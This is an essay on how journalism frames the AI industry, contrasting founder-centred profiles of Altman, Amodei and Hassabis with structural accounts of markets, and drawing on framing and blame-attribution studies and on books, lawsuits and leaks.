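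Springer and Harwood ran a more controlled test with 197 students. Most read an article in favor of abolishing Social Security, the American state pension. Some versions featured a retired man who wanted to abolish it, and another used statistics. Students who read about a man were more likely to agree with the article. They also became more likely to think that people are responsible for their own retirement if the man was a wealthy former chief executive, but not if memory problems had forced him to retire. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the students rated both men as equally typical of older people.

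*Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) found nearly the opposite of Iyengar's result outside the laboratory. It compared the answers of 3,270 Dutch people with the news they had followed about the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015. Episodic coverage made them blame individual citizens less. It also made them blame politicians less, while thematic coverage made them blame politicians more, but mainly among respondents on the economic right.

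### When the person in the story has power

Iyengar's poverty stories were about people with little power over their situation, so his results may not apply to a profile of Altman. Experiments on wrongdoers are more relevant to such a profile. Ostfeld and Mutz cite a 2005 study by Small and Loewenstein, who found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one, even when they learn nothing else about him.

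In a 2019 experiment, Goddard and colleagues gave 999 people one of three versions of a news story about a driver who hit a pedestrian. Readers blamed the driver more when the sentences focused on him than when they focused on the pedestrian. Readers of the third version, which put the crash in the context of other crashes, were more likely to want safer roads.

Describing a person favorably may not reduce how much readers blame them. Simmons (2019) tested an article about a police shooting that stressed the officer's excellent record, expecting readers to blame him less. The evidence for that effect was inconclusive, though readers' race and ideology did affect whom they blamed.

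Most AI stories describe a person and give some background, which can weaken readers' reaction to the person. In 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about a seven-year-old girl from Mali gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43. A paragraph on the chip market might likewise make readers less angry at an executive, or less impressed by him.

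A thematic story also lets readers apply their own explanations. Matthes found that people's tendency to explain behavior by character affected whom they blamed after a thematic story but not after an episodic one. Someone who already distrusts Altman might therefore still blame him after reading an article about market incentives.

None of these studies were about AI. They make it plausible that a story about Altman leads readers to judge him more strongly, but they don't show whether such a story would make readers more or less willing to regulate his company.

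### The founders as main characters

Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, interviewed more than 250 people for *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. It is especially good on why OpenAI's board stopped trusting him. She reports that he told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model could skip a safety review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer didn't confirm it. Competition may explain why Altman wanted to skip the review, but not why he would mislead a colleague about it. A biography of one man is less useful for explaining why Google and Meta were also racing.

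Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) partly solves this problem by following two founders, Altman and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis spent years trying to win DeepMind more independence from Google and failed, while OpenAI's nonprofit came to depend on Microsoft's money. The two men have different temperaments but ended up in similar positions, which supports a structural explanation. Still, both had already decided to build powerful AI. A researcher who decided against founding a lab would have no place in the book, though such people are also evidence on whether anyone had a choice.

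Magazine profiles focus even more on character. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman under the headline "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The question matters if one man has that much control, but it can also lead readers to look for a more trustworthy man instead of asking why anyone should have it.

Alex Kantrowitz's 2025 profile of Dario Amodei, in the newsletter *Big Technology*, reports that Amodei's father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. His father's death helps explain why Amodei thinks slow progress leads to deaths and why he dislikes being called a doomer. It doesn't explain why he chose to sell frontier models, since someone with the same grief could have gone into medical research or funded it.

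In December 2025, *TIME* chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. One cover recreated a 1932 photograph of ironworkers eating lunch on a steel beam, with eight technology leaders in their place, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The cover showed that the boom involves chipmakers and researchers as well as one famous founder, but it also put mostly executives where the original had workers. The magazine credited these people with creating the age of AI, yet declared that there would be "no turning back or opting out". This gives the executives credit for the technology while making it seem pointless to ask them to stop.

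### Stories about the system

The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (2025) is mostly about companies and markets. It argues that a few firms control the computing power, data and customers that everyone else in AI needs, and that talk of superintelligence and a race with China helps them avoid regulation. It explains why Anthropic would depend on companies like Amazon and Google whatever its founders believed. It explains less well why companies in similar positions behave differently. In 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money and computing power, but OpenAI released its chatbot while Anthropic held its own back.

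Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which came out on the same day as *The Optimist*, combines the two approaches. Hao describes Altman's ambition and his talent for persuading investors. She also visits people who bear some of the harms of AI development, including Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labeling disturbing text for OpenAI, and Chileans who opposed a Google data center because they feared for their water supply. She compares the AI companies to empires that take other people's resources, exploit their labor and claim to bring progress.

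The two parts of Hao's book need different evidence. If Altman had never joined OpenAI, some other company might still have hired low-paid workers in Kenya, and Google would still have wanted data centers. Hao connects the two parts by arguing that nobody else was about to spend so much on scale, which implies that Altman's decisions made the whole system larger. Without that claim, the book would contain a good biography and a good account of an industry, but little reason to think Altman caused the system.

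Structural reporting can also get its facts wrong. Hao originally wrote that the planned data center in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. She corrected this after the blogger Andy Masley showed that the comparison rested on a unit error. Readers can check a claim like that, using public figures and a calculator, much more easily than they can check a biographer's judgment of what Altman wanted.

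### Flattered founders and missing people

Critics of founder stories complain that even hostile profiles flatter their subjects by treating them as the people who shape history. An article that calls Altman the most dangerous man in the world also makes him look extremely important to investors. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but presents them as frightening.

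There is evidence that people give leaders too much credit and blame. In 1985, Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich published studies on what they called the romance of leadership. In their experiments, people were most likely to attribute a company's results to its leader when the results were extremely good or extremely bad. The AI boom is an extreme result, so readers and reporters may exaggerate what its leaders did. But the leaders' role may still have been large. Altman, for example, overruled his staff to release ChatGPT.

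The opposite complaint is that structural writing hides the people responsible. A reader of "Competition is pushing AI companies to cut corners" doesn't learn who cut a corner or who approved it. In a 2010 study, Fausey and Boroditsky asked people to judge the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some read that he "ripped the costume" and others that "the costume ripped". Even when both groups had watched the video, the first group wanted him to pay 53% more in fines.

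A story that focuses only on Sam Altman, or blames only "the market", leaves out the investors who financed him and the officials who declined to regulate him. A reporter could avoid this by naming more of the people involved, such as the director who voted for a release or the senator who blocked an audit bill.

### Access, lawsuits and leaks

Reporters can interview a founder like Altman, which they can't do with a system like the market for computing power. Companies can also choose which reporters get interviews. Before the books by Hagey and Hao came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. Hao has said that the company refused to speak to her for three years after she published a critical profile of it in 2020. Access made it easier for Hagey to describe Altman's view of events, but it didn't stop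 her from publishing damaging details.

OpenAI also pays some of the publishers that cover it. The owners of *TIME*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New Yorker* have agreed to license their articles to the company. The *Journal* and *The New Yorker* have published critical reporting on Altman, which suggests that these deals haven't prevented criticism, though they could still affect which smaller stories an editor pursues.

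Lawsuits tend to produce stories about people because plaintiffs have to prove what particular people did, knew or promised. Musk's case against OpenAI made public Greg Brockman's private diary, in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. It also produced testimony from Ilya Sutskever about a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Reporters have no comparable record of what thousands of investors were thinking.

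The US government's antitrust suit against Google led to the release of a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in AI. The email comes from one man, but it is evidence that an executive felt competitive pressure three years before ChatGPT was released.

Leaks can shift coverage from a company's rules to its chief executive. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that OpenAI could take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published documents he had signed that contained such provisions, and much of the attention moved from the contracts to whether he was telling the truth. That was a fair question, but the contracts would have kept employees from criticizing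 OpenAI whether or not he had read them.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

Both kinds of reporter can use executives' own statements about danger. One might cite Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe as evidence that he knowingly gambles with other people's lives, while another might cite it as evidence that even a frightened man keeps racing, so replacing him would change little. To tell which of them is right, they would also need to find out whether he had a chance to slow down and what he expected to happen if he did.

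Reporters also help decide how far an executive's explanation spreads. Brutger and Guisinger argue in *Framing Layoffs* (2021) that news about a factory closure changes whom the public holds responsible when it cites foreign competition, government policy or market conditions. If the same is true of AI, an article that quotes a chief executive saying China leaves him no choice may reduce the blame he gets. Reporters can include the quotation, but should add what is known about China's plans and about the decisions the company made before anyone at the company mentioned China.

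The statement on extinction risk from AI that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023 didn't mention who was creating the risk. A headline that repeated its wording would leave the companies out too. An equally accurate headline would be "Heads of three AI companies say the technology they are building could kill everyone".
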